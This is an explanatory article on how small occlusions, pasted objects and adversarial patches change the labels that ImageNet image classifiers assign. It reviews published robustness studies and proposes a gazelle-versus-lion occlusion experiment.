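# How small occlusions and patches change the labels given by ImageNet classifiers

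## How an image classifier chooses a label, and what counts as a small edit

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "gazelle" or "teapot". The best ones are neural networks, which learn the task from a large number of labelled photographs instead of following hand-written rules. Covering or replacing a small part of a photograph may change the network's label, even though a person still sees the same object. Most of the documented cases concern networks trained on a single dataset, ImageNet, so the make-up of that dataset matters.

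### ImageNet and its labels

ImageNet contains about 14 million photographs under 21,841 concepts, but "ImageNet classifier" nearly always means a network trained on a smaller part of it, the 1,000 categories of a yearly competition that began in 2010. This part has about 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs, fifty per category, on which researchers usually report accuracy. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers found candidate pictures by entering each category's name and synonyms into search engines, in several languages. Paid online workers then voted on whether each picture contained the object, and their instructions encouraged them to keep cluttered pictures and partly hidden objects. Networks trained on these photographs have therefore already been trained on some partly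 hidden objects.

Each photograph has exactly one label. Lion, gazelle, impala and hartebeest have separate entries in ImageNet's official list, the *browse synsets*. The organisers made sure that no category on the list contains another, so there is no general "antelope" label. A network whose scores suggest an antelope must still choose a particular kind.

Researchers score classifiers in two ways. Top-1 accuracy is the share of pictures whose highest-scoring label matches the official one. Top-5 accuracy is the share whose official label is among the five highest-scoring. *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016) reports a top-1 error of 23.0% and a top-5 error of 6.7% for a 152-layer network, so for about one picture in six the official label was in the top five but not first. Networks have improved a lot since then. EVA-02, one of the strongest, reached 91.3% top-1 accuracy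 in the tests that Volkov, Kisel and colleagues ran on the original labels in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026). A label flip is a change in the top-1 label caused by an edit, and the old label may have dropped only to second place.

### From pixels to scores

An image classifier receives a colour photograph of a gazelle, cropped to 224 by 224 pixels, as 150,528 numbers, which are the red, green and blue values of its 50,176 pixels.

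A convolutional neural network (CNN) passes these numbers through a stack of layers, each of which slides its own set of small filters across the whole image. A filter is a grid of learned weights. At each position, it multiplies the numbers beneath it by its weights and adds the results, which gives a map of where the filter's pattern occurs. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet, the family of CNNs that serves as the standard example. Its first layer moves 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels across the image, two pixels at a time, and produces maps of 112 by 112. Later layers shrink the maps to 56, 28, 14 and finally 7 positions on a side, while the number of maps grows. The 50-layer version ends with 2,048 maps of 7 by 7. The network averages each map over its 49 positions, and a last layer turns the 2,048 averages into 1,000 raw scores,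 called logits, one per label.

Both closing steps are plain weighted sums, so their order does not matter. Write $h_c$ for the 2,048 numbers at position $c$ of the final grid, $w_k$ for the last layer's weights for label $k$ and $b_k$ for a constant. Then

$$z_k = b_k + \frac{1}{49}\sum_{c=1}^{49} w_k \cdot h_c .$$

The logit for "lion" is an average of 49 local lion scores, plus a constant, so one extreme score can shift it a lot. Each score can depend on much more than its own 32-by-32-pixel square of the image, because every 3-by-3 filter along the way also takes in neighbouring positions. In the 50-layer network, the receptive field of a final position (the part of the image that can affect it) is 483 pixels across, which is wider than the whole photograph.

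The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) instead cuts the image into square tiles, usually 16 pixels on a side. An image of height $H$ and width $W$ yields $N = HW/P^2$ tiles of side $P$, which for the gazelle photograph makes 224 × 224 / 256 = 196. A learned linear map turns each tile's 768 colour values into a vector. The network adds a second learned vector that encodes the tile's position, and puts one extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The sequence then passes through the transformer layers, of which the smallest version in the paper has twelve. Their central operation is self-attention, in which every vector receives a weighted mixture of information from all the others, with weights computed from the vectors themselves. Finally, a linear layer computes the 1,000 logits from the class token alone.

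A CNN has locality built in and combines distant parts of the picture only over many layers, whereas in a vision transformer an edited tile can influence all the other tiles after a single layer. Because they lack this built-in locality, early transformers trained on ImageNet alone without strong regularisation were a few percentage points less accurate than ResNets of similar size, and they matched or beat them only after training on far more pictures. In both designs, a small edit can affect how the network processes the rest of the picture.

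### Softmax, margin and the decision boundary

To turn logits into probabilities, the network applies the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{1000} e^{z_j}} .$$

Divide the probability of one label by that of another and the long sum cancels:

$$\frac{p_a}{p_b} = e^{\,z_a - z_b} .$$

The ratio depends only on the difference between the two logits, whatever the other 998 are doing. A lead of 1 makes a label about 2.7 times as probable as its rival, and a lead of 3 about 20 times. Softmax also never changes the order of the labels, so to find the winner one can ignore the probabilities and compare logits. The useful quantity is the margin, the logit of the current label $a$ minus the logit of its strongest rival:

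$$m = z_a - \max_{j \neq a} z_j .$$

An edit changes the label when it pushes $m$ below zero by lowering the current label's logit, raising another label's logit, or doing both.

An invented example shows how small a change in the logits may be enough to change the label. Suppose the photograph gives gazelle a logit of 9.0, impala 8.2 and lion 7.0, and every other label has negligible probability. The margin is 0.8, and gazelle is about seven times as probable as lion. An edit then lowers both antelope logits by 1.5 and raises lion's by 0.6. The logits become 7.5, 6.7 and 7.6, and the network returns "lion". The probabilities are now 39% for gazelle, 18% for impala and 43% for lion. Lion wins even though the two antelopes are more probable together, because their probability is divided between two labels. This can also happen with ImageNet's actual labels. Basart (2021), in *Towards Robustness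 of Neural Networks*, notes that many ImageNet classes look very much alike and that classifiers disperse their probability among them.

A decision boundary is the set of images at which two labels tie for first place. With only two labels, say gazelle and lion, we can plot each photograph as a dot, with its gazelle logit on the horizontal axis and its lion logit on the vertical axis. The boundary is the diagonal, where the logits are equal. The classifier labels dots below the diagonal gazelle and dots above it lion, and a gazelle dot's margin is its horizontal distance to the diagonal. An edit moves the dot, and the label flips if the dot crosses the diagonal. The real boundaries are much harder to picture, because there are 1,000 labels and each photograph is a point with 150,528 coordinates, one per colour value, in a space divided by curved boundaries that nobody can draw. But the two-label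 plot is still enough to distinguish the two basic ways an edit can cross a boundary, which are changing a few coordinates a lot and changing all of them a little.

### How small is small?

A local edit changes only the pixel values inside one small region. A square of 32 by 32 pixels covers 1,024 of the photograph's 50,176 pixels, about 2%, and a square of 56 by 56 covers one sixteenth. In a vision transformer with 16-pixel tiles, the smaller square touches four of the 196 tiles if it lines up with the grid and as many as nine if it does not.

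Whether an edit covering 2% of an image is small depends on what it covers. Russakovsky and colleagues found that the box around an object fills 35.8% of the image on average across ImageNet's categories, so a 32-by-32 square hides roughly 6% of a typical box and a 56-by-56 square about 17%. But in the same team's images for a related task, finding every object in a scene, sunglasses take up only 1.3% of the image on average and ping-pong balls 1.5%. The smaller square could cover one of these objects completely, and failing to recognise it then would not be a flaw in the network. A fair test needs an edit that leaves the object recognisable to a person, and keeping the edit's area small does not guarantee this.

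Local edits also differ in where their content comes from. An occluder is a plain or natural object, such as a grey square or a branch, that covers part of the image and was not computed to fool the network. It mostly removes evidence, although a square's edges and colour also affect the scores. A pasted natural object, such as a piece of one photograph placed in another, adds real evidence for another label. Choosing the piece so that the network misclassifies the image is called a copy/paste attack.

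To make an adversarial patch, a computer adjusts the patch's pixels until a network gives a wrong label, so the patch need not resemble anything in nature. It can work even as a printed sticker. Other edits change only a handful of pixels, sometimes just one. These edits are too small to contain a recognisable object, and the attacker has to search for pixel positions and colours that change the label.

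What we can infer from a label change depends on the kind of edit. If a grey square changes the label, this suggests that the original label scored only slightly higher than the next one, or that the classifier relied heavily on whatever the square hid. If the patch was found by searching through thousands of candidates, the change shows only that such a patch exists, not how often one would occur by accident.

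Small occlusions and patches differ from the best-known attack of this kind, which alters the entire image. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) shows a photograph of a panda that a network labels "gibbon" with high confidence after an attacker adds a faint layer of noise. Both animals are ImageNet classes. To compute the noise, the attacker uses the network's gradient, which gives the direction of change for each pixel that would raise the wrong label's score, and shifts every pixel slightly in that direction. OpenAI defines adversarial examples as inputs that an attacker has designed to make a model err. This definition also covers a patch computed for that purpose, however visible it is, but not a plain grey square placed without that intent.

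A rough calculation compares a small patch with faint noise over the whole image. If the margin were a simple weighted sum of the colour values, with all weights the same size, noise that shifts every value by at most $\varepsilon$ levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255 could change the margin in proportion to 150,528 × $\varepsilon$. A 32-by-32 patch controls only 3,072 values, but it can shift each of them by up to 255 levels. The two effects are equal at $\varepsilon$ ≈ 5, so a patch on 2% of the image could change the margin at most as much as whole-image noise of about five levels per value, which is hard to notice. Real networks are not weighted sums, and their sensitivity is far from uniform, so this number does not predict how any of them behave. But it makes it less surprising that large changes to a small region can have the same effect as faint noise.

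### When a changed label is a mistake

A changed label is not always an error, because the classifier must choose one label out of 1,000 even when a picture shows several objects. Russakovsky and colleagues, who ran the ImageNet competition, give the example of a picture labelled "strawberry" that shows both a strawberry and an apple. An algorithm has no way to tell which of the two it should name. They adopted the top-5 measure so that an algorithm could name several objects without penalty.

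Volkov and colleagues had trained annotators re-examine the 50,000 validation images and found objects from more than one category in 33.3% of them. Another 3.8% contained nothing from the list, and about 12% of the original labels were wrong. The original team's spot check had found only 5 errors in 1,500 test images. Part of the gap probably arose because the early workers saw a category and had to confirm that the picture contained it. A layperson asked to confirm a horned viper will readily accept a sidewinder, a near-identical snake, and the new count includes this error. The new annotators are not wildlife experts either, so their 12% is an estimate. The official label also may not name the most prominent object, since it typically reflects the search query that fetched the picture.

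Some labels even name the same thing. "Laptop" and "notebook computer" are separate entries, but *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) treats them as interchangeable when scoring answers. A change from one to the other is a flip by the definition above, but it isn't a mistake. The paper's tests also suggest how much classifiers learn the dataset's labelling habits. On the 625 categories that the team had relabelled by then, the accuracy of GPT-4o, a general chatbot model that can also describe pictures in free text, rose from 76.4% to 82.4% when the corrected labels replaced the old ones. The accuracy of EVA-02, which was trained on ImageNet's own labels, stayed at about 90%.

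Whether a new label on an edited picture is a mistake depends on whether it refers to something in the picture. If someone pastes a Granny Smith, the only apple variety on the list, into a photograph of a strawberry, "Granny Smith" becomes a defensible answer even if the strawberry is far larger. If a grey square covers part of a gazelle and the classifier answers "lion", that can safely be called a mistake as long as a person can still see the gazelle, because there is no lion in the picture.

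## A gazelle labelled as a lion: what is documented

The gazelle labelled as a lion is for now only an illustration, since no published case of exactly this mistake seems to exist. Searches of research papers and the wider web, using terms for patches, occlusion, saliency maps (pictures of which pixels mattered to a label) and counterfactual explanations (edits that would have changed the label), found no ImageNet classifier that went from gazelle to lion because something small covered part of the animal. It may still have happened, because researchers often print the labels of their example pictures inside figures, where a text search can miss them, and anyone with a laptop could have produced this change without publishing it.

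### Lions in the early papers

Early work on fooling classifiers mentions a lion, but the example does not involve covering part of the image. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) mentions a lion that is labelled a "library" after a change too faint for people to notice. It credits the finding to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), whose text mentions neither a lion nor a library. In that paper's printed examples for AlexNet, an early ImageNet CNN, every altered picture is labelled "ostrich". The 2014 paper probably used the lion and the library only to illustrate the general finding.

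An article on the website Portside retells the example as something Szegedy's team had shown to be possible by "altering a few pixels". It still presents the lion only as an example, but it describes a change to the whole image as a local edit. Szegedy and colleagues had searched for the smallest overall change that would produce a label of their choice, and that change could fall anywhere in the image. For AlexNet, the average change was about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the usual 256 levels per colour value.

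They report that this search succeeded on every picture they tried, so noise computed for the purpose could almost certainly have made AlexNet label a gazelle "lion". Nobody seems to have documented a small, plain cover that has the same effect.

The other lion example in the paper by Nguyen and colleagues, given in the abstract, is an image of static that the network labels "lion" with near certainty (the introduction uses a motorcycle instead). To make such images, they started with random pixels, had a program mutate them, and kept whichever version AlexNet scored highest for a given class. High confidence was hard to achieve. After 20,000 rounds, the program had found images with at least 99% confidence for 45 classes, but the median confidence over all 1,000 classes was only about 22%. The result doesn't bear directly on occlusion, but it does mean that a patch could raise the lion score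 without containing anything a person would call a lion.

### Antelopes with the wrong label

In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested how far a classifier's answer depends on the framing of the picture. They resized each image to 36 sizes and cropped each size at nine positions, which makes 324 versions. In one published example, a vision transformer with 32-pixel tiles labels a picture of a magpie as two different antelopes, depending on the framing. The standard central crop gives "impala", at 65.63%. A second framing gives "gazelle", at 40.51%, and two more give the correct label, "magpie", at 60.23% and 83.78%. The picture probably also contains an antelope, so "impala" may correctly describe part of it.

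Reframing also differs from covering because it resizes what remains as well as cutting parts away. Still, it flips labels surprisingly often. In the same study, ResNet-50 labelled 75.75% of ImageNet pictures correctly with the standard crop, and 96.78% when the team counted a picture as correct if any of its 324 versions got the right label. So for at least 21% of the pictures, the standard crop gives a wrong label and some other framing gives the right one. Luck explains some of this, since 324 random guesses would include the right label for 32.4% of pictures. But it can't explain most of it, because the 36 most useful framings were enough to reach 94.46%, against 3.6% for 36 random guesses.

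The closest source for mislabelled photographs of actual gazelles is *Towards Automatic Wild Animal Monitoring* (Gómez, Salazar and Vargas, 2016). The team used pictures from Serengeti National Park taken by camera traps, which are cameras triggered by passing animals. They took networks trained on ImageNet and replaced the last layer with one that chooses among 26 classes of local wildlife and people. Two of these classes are for lions (males, and females with cubs), so the networks could have chosen "lion". Of the eight errors shown in the paper, four are photographs of Grant's gazelles, which the networks labelled Thomson's gazelle, impala, giraffe and hyena.

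Grant's gazelle was the hardest class. A 101-layer ResNet labelled 65.0% of the gazelle pictures correctly, compared with 88.9% over all classes. Gómez and colleagues had cropped the pictures by hand to the animal or its visible part. They don't report which labels the other 35% received, so some may have been labelled as lions.

The team attributed several of the printed errors to photographs that show too little of the animal. The gazelle labelled as a giraffe seems to be one of these, although their discussion mixes up some of the pictures. If so, it is the closest documented case to a gazelle labelled as a lion, because part of the gazelle is out of view and the network labels it as an animal that looks very different. But there is no second photograph with the hidden part restored, so we can't tell whether the missing part caused the error. The team also suspected that the network used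 greyness as a cue for hyenas. Most of their hyena pictures were grey, because hyenas tend to walk past at night, and a buffalo calf in a grey picture was labelled a hyena.

A partial view doesn't always lead to a strange label. *Iterative Human and Automated Identification of Wildlife Images* (2021) describes a network that recognised an elephant from its trunk and a leg, in a picture that human volunteers had marked "unknown". In *Resolve, Clear, or Defer* (2026), a newer system that compares each animal with stored examples correctly names a zebra from its head and upper body. The system also makes a less strange error, labelling a Chinese serow, a goat-like animal, as a sambar deer after four of the five closest stored examples were sambar. These pictures were hand-picked, so they can't be used to estimate how often strange or milder errors occur.

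### What it would take for lion to win

Suppose a clear photograph gives gazelle a logit of 9, impala 8 and lion 3. These numbers and the edits in the table are invented. Lion starts much further behind than in the earlier invented example, where a small change was enough to make it the top label.

| Invented edit | Gazelle | Impala | Lion | Highest of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 8 | 3 | gazelle |
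| Cover the horns | 7 | 8 | 3 | impala |
| Paste lion fur on the flank | 8 | 7 | 5 | gazelle |
| Cover most of the animal | 2.5 | 2 | 3 | lion |
| Add a patch computed to raise "lion" | 9 | 8 | 9.5 | lion |

Let $r$ be the rise in lion's logit, and let $d_g$ and $d_i$ be the falls in the logits of gazelle and impala. Lion beats both antelopes when

$$r + d_g > 6 \quad\text{and}\quad r + d_i > 5 .$$

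An edit that doesn't change the antelope logits must therefore add more than 6 to lion's logit. Covering the horns lowers that requirement only to 5, because impala then has the highest logit. An edit could instead remove the antelope evidence, but then both antelope logits have to fall a long way, and lion must also beat the other 997 labels. These include hyena, cheetah and hartebeest, any of which could easily start above 3.

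Probabilities can mislead here. If we consider only the gazelle and lion labels, covering the horns raises the probability of lion almost threefold, from 0.18% to 0.49%, even though the lion logit stays the same and only the gazelle logit falls.

*Where do Models go Wrong?* (2021) describes a small experiment in which a seal and a boat were cut out of one photograph of a great white shark and pasted into 40 others that ResNet-50 had labelled correctly. The probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of the 40, by 3.75% on average. The paper's tentative explanation is that the network had learned to associate killer whales with a sea creature next to something man-made. If so, the pasted objects added evidence for the wrong label. The increase was small, though, and part of it may have come from covering parts of the original photographs.

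This suggests a testable prediction. Covering part of a gazelle without adding a pattern should mostly change the label to impala, hartebeest or another lookalike, while a distant label such as lion should usually require an edit that raises the lion score.

There are reasons to doubt it. Similar labels probably respond to many of the same features. When Nguyen and colleagues evolved images for three kinds of lizard, a single run produced much the same picture for all three. A cover that hides something common to all antelopes could therefore lower all their logits and let a non-antelope label win. Lions and gazelles also live on the same dry grassland, so once the animal is mostly hidden, the background may fit "lion" well. And the giraffe label, if the partial view really caused it, is a distant label that won with nothing pasted into the image.

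### An experiment that would settle the pair

The test can be done with existing technology. It would start with ImageNet's fifty validation photographs of gazelles. People should first check that each one shows a gazelle and no lion. Each network would then be tested only on the photographs it labels "gazelle" before any edit. A reasonable choice of networks would be ResNet-50, a vision transformer with 16-pixel tiles, and a stronger recent model such as EVA-02. The test should also include several separately trained copies of the ResNet, to check that a change of label isn't specific to one training run.

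If none of the fifty pictures flips to lion, the true share that would flip could still be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level. More pictures could come from ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult but unedited photographs. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019) lists both gazelle and lion among the collection's 200 classes. Taesiri and colleagues found that ResNet-50 labels only 0.21% of ImageNet-A correctly with the standard crop, so the extra gazelle pictures would be useful mainly for testing stronger networks.

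The next step is to cover part of each picture with a square 16, 32 or 56 pixels wide, the smallest of which hides only 0.5% of the image. Moving the squares in steps of 8 pixels gives 729, 625 and 484 positions, or 1,838 edited versions of each photograph for each type of fill. With so many attempts per picture, a single "lion" label would show only that the flip is possible, so the share of positions that produce it is needed to judge whether it is likely. Squares that land entirely on the background serve as a control, since they hide none of the gazelle.

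*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) compares grey and black covers with layer masking, a method intended to make a network ignore the hidden region. ResNet-50 performed much better under layer masking, so part of the effect of a plain square comes from the square itself. If the label changes with grey, black and blurred fillings, and also under layer masking, the missing piece of gazelle is much more likely to be the cause.

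A second round would paste pieces of lion photographs into the gazelle picture. *Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Goyal, Wu and colleagues, 2019) provides a template. Its method takes a picture of one class and a "distractor" picture of another, and looks for a region in each such that pasting the distractor's region over the first picture's pushes the label towards the distractor's class. Because this method searches for swaps that work, the experiment also needs lion pieces chosen and placed at random. Each lion piece should have controls of the same size in the same position: part of a teapot, a patch of dry grass, a piece of another gazelle, and the lion piece itself with its pixels shuffled, which keeps the colours but destroys the fur texture. If the teapot piece shifts the label towards "lion" as much as the lion piece does, the effect doesn't depend on what the lion piece shows.

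The experimenters would record all 1,000 logits for every version and show the edited pictures to people who haven't seen the originals. They would exclude versions in which viewers no longer recognise a gazelle, or at least an antelope.

The expectation is wrong if grey squares produce the label "lion" about as often as "impala". If a grey square does produce "lion", the logits will help explain why. If the lion logit stayed near its original value, the square changed the label by removing evidence for an antelope. If it rose, either the hidden part had been evidence against "lion" or the square itself added evidence for it.

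## A grey square moved across a photograph

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether a CNN locates the object in a photograph or just uses the surroundings. They trained an eight-layer network, similar to AlexNet, on ImageNet, then slid a grey square over test photographs and observed how the network's output changed. Researchers still use this method to find out which parts of a picture a network relies on.

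### Drawing the maps

The procedure only requires running the network many times. Take a photograph with true label $y$, and let $x_u$ be the same photograph with a grey square at position $u$. For each position, record the probability of the true label and the name of the top label:

$$P(u) = p_y(x_u), \qquad L(u) = \arg\max_k z_k(x_u) .$$

*A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes moving the square by a fixed step from left to right and top to bottom until it has crossed the whole image. Colouring each position by $P(u)$ gives a probability map, which is lowest where the square reduced the probability most. Colouring each position by $L(u)$ gives a label map.

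The probability map and the label map can look quite different. If covering some part of the photograph lowers the true label's probability from 95% to 55%, the probability map shows a large drop there, but the label map doesn't change, because all the other labels together have only 45%. If the true label starts at 40% and the next most likely label at 38%, a drop too small to notice on the probability map may change the label.

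The maps can also miss important parts. If either of a gazelle's horns is enough for the network to recognise it, covering one at a time will hardly change the probability, so neither will look important.

Zeiler and Fergus published maps for three photographs. The probability of the correct label dropped a lot when the square covered the object, so they concluded that the network locates objects. They also recorded the strongest feature map in the network's fifth layer, which often responded to something else. In a photograph of a car, this map responded most to the lettering, but covering the wheel lowered the probability of the correct label more. In a photograph with several objects, it responded to faces, whereas the label depended on the dog. A strong response inside the network therefore isn't necessarily strong evidence for the label, since later layers may give it little weight.

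### The Pomeranian and the tennis ball

The best-known of the three photographs shows a Pomeranian dog and a ball. For most positions of the square, the top label is "Pomeranian". When the square covers the dog's face but not the ball, the top label becomes "tennis ball".

It is hard to call this a mistake, since "tennis ball" is one of ImageNet's labels and the ball is in full view. But the rest of the dog is visible too, and someone asked for the main subject of the picture would probably still say "dog". The label flipped because this network's evidence for "Pomeranian" was concentrated in the face, and "tennis ball" was the strongest label left once the face was covered. We can't tell from the flip whether the logit for "tennis ball" rose, since its probability would have increased either way.

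The network confuses an Afghan hound with "ice lolly" in one photograph, probably the one with several objects. This is a closer parallel to a gazelle labelled as a lion. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) calls the predictions for the Pomeranian sensible but considers the confusion with "ice lolly" a reason to investigate further.

Zeiler and Fergus also checked whether covering the same part has the same effect on different dogs. They covered the left eye, the right eye or the nose in five photographs of dogs and measured how much the resulting feature changes differed between dogs. In the fifth layer, the difference was 0.067 to 0.079 for these parts, compared with 0.107 for randomly chosen places. By the seventh layer, the gap had almost disappeared (0.068 to 0.069, compared with 0.073). Covering an eye seems to change the features in the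 middle of the network in a similar way across dogs, although five dogs are not much evidence.

### When the cover becomes evidence

An occlusion map is supposed to measure the effect of removing part of the picture. But a CNN can't process a picture with a hole in it, so the hole has to be filled, and the network's filters respond to the filling as they would to any other part of the picture.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured how much this matters. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs into 196 tiles of 16 by 16 pixels and removed progressively more of them. For ResNet-50, they painted the removed tiles black. For ViT-S, a small vision transformer, they deleted the removed tiles' vectors before the first attention layer, so the network received only the remaining tiles.

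When random black tiles covered half of each image, ResNet-50's labels shifted towards a few unrelated categories, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". These labels make some sense, since scattered black squares look like a crossword. In one example, ResNet-50 labelled a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which tiles were black. ViT-S labelled the same image "flatworm" every time except once, when it chose "sea slug".

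ResNet-50 also changed its labels quickly when Jain and colleagues blacked out the least important tiles first, which suggests that the black tiles themselves caused many of the changes. The team measured how similar the new labels were to the old ones using WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. By the time a quarter of the image was black, ResNet-50's new labels were largely unrelated to the picture. When ViT-S changed its label, the new one was usually still related.

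This complicates the prediction that a partly covered gazelle will mostly be labeled as an impala or another lookalike. The prediction fits how ViT-S behaved, but a ResNet-50 might well label a gazelle behind many black tiles as "crossword puzzle" rather than as any kind of antelope.

The comparison isn't quite fair, because ResNet-50 had to process black tiles and ViT-S didn't. Jain and colleagues also tested ViT-S with black tiles. It did worse than when the tiles were deleted, but still much better than ResNet-50. Both networks were trained on images varied only by random cropping and mirroring, so the transformer's advantage didn't come from practice with covered pictures.

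Changing the colour of the tiles doesn't remove the bias. ResNet-50 had similar problems with the average colour, a random colour for each image and random coloured pixels. Blurring the tiles helped somewhat, but a blurred region still contains information about what it hides. The bias also appeared with tiles from 14 to 56 pixels wide, though it was weaker for the largest.

The choice of colour can change which parts of a picture seem to matter. LIME, a popular explanation method, switches many regions on and off at random and estimates how much each contributes to the label. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight fill colours. For ResNet-50, the regions it ranked as most important for different colours agreed barely more often than random selections would. A single moving square disturbs the picture far less than LIME does, so occlusion maps should be more reliable. It still makes sense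 to draw them with at least two fills.

The clearest demonstration that the black itself harms classification comes from a test that covered no part of the photograph. In *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021) shrank each photograph to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224-by-224 image. The photograph lost detail but remained whole, and about two thirds of the resulting image was black. ResNet-50 labelled 5.4% of these images correctly, while DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size, labelled 62.9% correctly.

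### How much of the image can disappear

In their main experiment, Naseer and colleagues divided all 50,000 validation photographs into the same 16-pixel tiles and set randomly chosen tiles to zero. With half the tiles gone, DeiT-S still labelled 70% of the photographs correctly, while ResNet-50 scored 0.1%, the same as random guessing. With 80% gone, which left about 39 of the 196 tiles, the best DeiT network still reached about 60%. With 90% gone, DeiT-B, a larger version of DeiT-S, reached 37%.

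Later measurements suggest that the difficulty with missing tiles is more specific to ResNet-50 and similar networks than these results made it seem, and doesn't extend to CNNs in general. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on 5,000 validation photographs and included ConvNeXt, a newer CNN, and Swin, a transformer that computes attention within small windows. The photographs must have been fairly easy, since ResNet-50 labelled 96.7% correctly before any tiles were removed.

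| Share of image hidden at random | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 97.8% | 97.5% | 97.6% |
| 10%, in 16-pixel tiles | 75.3% | 97.4% | 96.9% | 97.3% |
| 50%, in 16-pixel tiles | 2.4% | 88.8% | 89.2% | 93.3% |
| 80%, in 16-pixel tiles | 0.5% | 57.7% | 50.1% | 74.4% |
| 50%, in 8-pixel tiles | 0.6% | 58.1% | 40.0% | 88.4% |

ConvNeXt-B is a CNN, yet it does about as well as ViT-B with half the image missing, and better with 80% missing. Swin remains ahead of both. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) likewise found that ConvNeXt was only slightly behind Swin while less than half the image was missing, and much further behind after that. It also reports a test in which one object moved sideways in front of another in a computer-generated scene, much like the grey square, and Swin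 again did better.

Smaller squares do more damage even when they hide the same total area. The effect on ViT-B is probably due in part to its own grid. A black 16-pixel square that lines up with the grid hides one tile and leaves its neighbours intact, whereas 8-pixel squares can spoil part of nearly every tile. Naseer and colleagues had similarly found that vision transformers did best when the hidden squares matched their grid or a multiple of it. But shifting the squares off the grid didn't change the overall ranking, so alignment can't explain all of ViT-B's advantage over ResNet-50.

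For ResNet-50, artificial edges may matter more. If half of the 196 tiles turn black at random, black tiles will border visible ones in about 183 places, creating roughly 2,900 pixels of straight edge. A single black square of the same area has an outline of only about 630 pixels. If a network's filters respond to edges, the scattered tiles are likely to disrupt it much more than the single square would.

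This may also explain why ResNet-50 was more accurate when the most informative parts of a picture were hidden than when random parts were. Malik and colleagues used a second network to estimate which tiles contain the main object, then removed the tiles that held the top 40% of this information. ResNet-50 still labelled 60.2% of the pictures correctly, compared with 6.7% when a random 40% of the image was missing. ViT-B was less accurate after targeted hiding (89.7%) than after random hiding (92.8%), as one would expect.

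However, the two percentages measure different things. Naseer and colleagues, who designed the targeted version, point out that a tenth of the pixels may contain half of the information about an object. Targeted hiding therefore often removes fewer tiles, and they tend to lie next to each other. ResNet-50 apparently classifies an object with one large piece missing more accurately than a picture full of small holes.

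### Branches, fences and other real occluders

In real photographs, whatever hides an animal is rarely plain grey. Kassaw, Luzi and colleagues (2024) compared artificial covers with real ones in *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion*. They cut about 88,000 pictures of 23 kinds of object out of video frames and sorted them by whether none, up to half, or more than half of the object was hidden. They made artificial versions by adding boxes or cut-out objects to the unobstructed pictures. Every network they tested had been trained first on ImageNet and then on the unobstructed pictures only.

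This table gives the accuracy of four networks when more than half of the object is hidden:

| Network | Nothing hidden | Black box | Zebra-print box | Pasted object | Real occluder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.3% | 54.0% | 40.5% | 41.3% | 46.8% |
| ViT-B | 80.0% | 25.8% | 15.6% | 35.4% | 47.7% |
| DeiT-B | 86.2% | 74.8% | 35.9% | 73.1% | 57.4% |
| Swin-B with Mixup | 89.4% | 78.9% | 75.4% | 73.1% | 59.7% |

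(Mixup is a training method that blends pairs of pictures.) Swin, the strongest of the four and only a few points behind people in the same study, is far less accurate with a real occluder than with any artificial one. But the real occluders appear in different photographs, which may be harder for other reasons, such as crowded scenes, so the 19-point gap between a black box and a real occluder can't be attributed to the occluder alone.

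The results for ViT-B suggest that not all transformers are robust. It did worse than ResNet-50 with black boxes but slightly better with real occluders. Among the 14 networks, it ranked eleventh with real occluders and last with black boxes. Kassaw and colleagues nevertheless conclude that artificial occluders are good enough for ranking networks, and a statistical test supports this conclusion.

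DeiT-B lost more than twice as much accuracy to zebra print as to a pasted object, and "zebra" is one of the 23 labels. The box may have both hidden part of the animal and added evidence for a wrong label. This is a guess, because the published accuracies don't show which labels the network gave instead, but it would be easy to check.

Gijzen, Burghouts and Pelt (2026), in *OASIC*, avoided the problem of unequal photographs by keeping the hidden area fixed and changing only what filled it. They covered photographs of 196 types of car with irregular shapes filled with plain grey, smoke, leaves or rubble. The network was built on DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained on unlabelled pictures. Leaves and rubble harmed the network's performance more than grey or smoke did. Maps of the areas that most influenced the network suggest why. With grey covers, these areas stayed on the visible parts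 of the car, but with leaves and rubble they often moved to the occluder.

The occluder's shape matters as well as its area and texture. Kassaw and colleagues found that grids and thin lines, which resemble a fence, put Swin further behind people, while solid boxes hardly did. Occluders of 4 pixels or less were particularly harmful. The team suspects that they contaminate the tiles from which a transformer builds its description of the image, as the 8-pixel squares may do in ViT-B.

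### Training with erased regions

One remedy, which two papers proposed in August 2017, is to cover parts of the training photographs too. *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout* (2017) masks one continuous section of each training picture. *Random Erasing Data Augmentation* (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, 2017) fills a randomly chosen rectangle with random values. Both methods keep the original label, so a photograph of a Pomeranian is still labelled "Pomeranian" even if the dog's face is erased.

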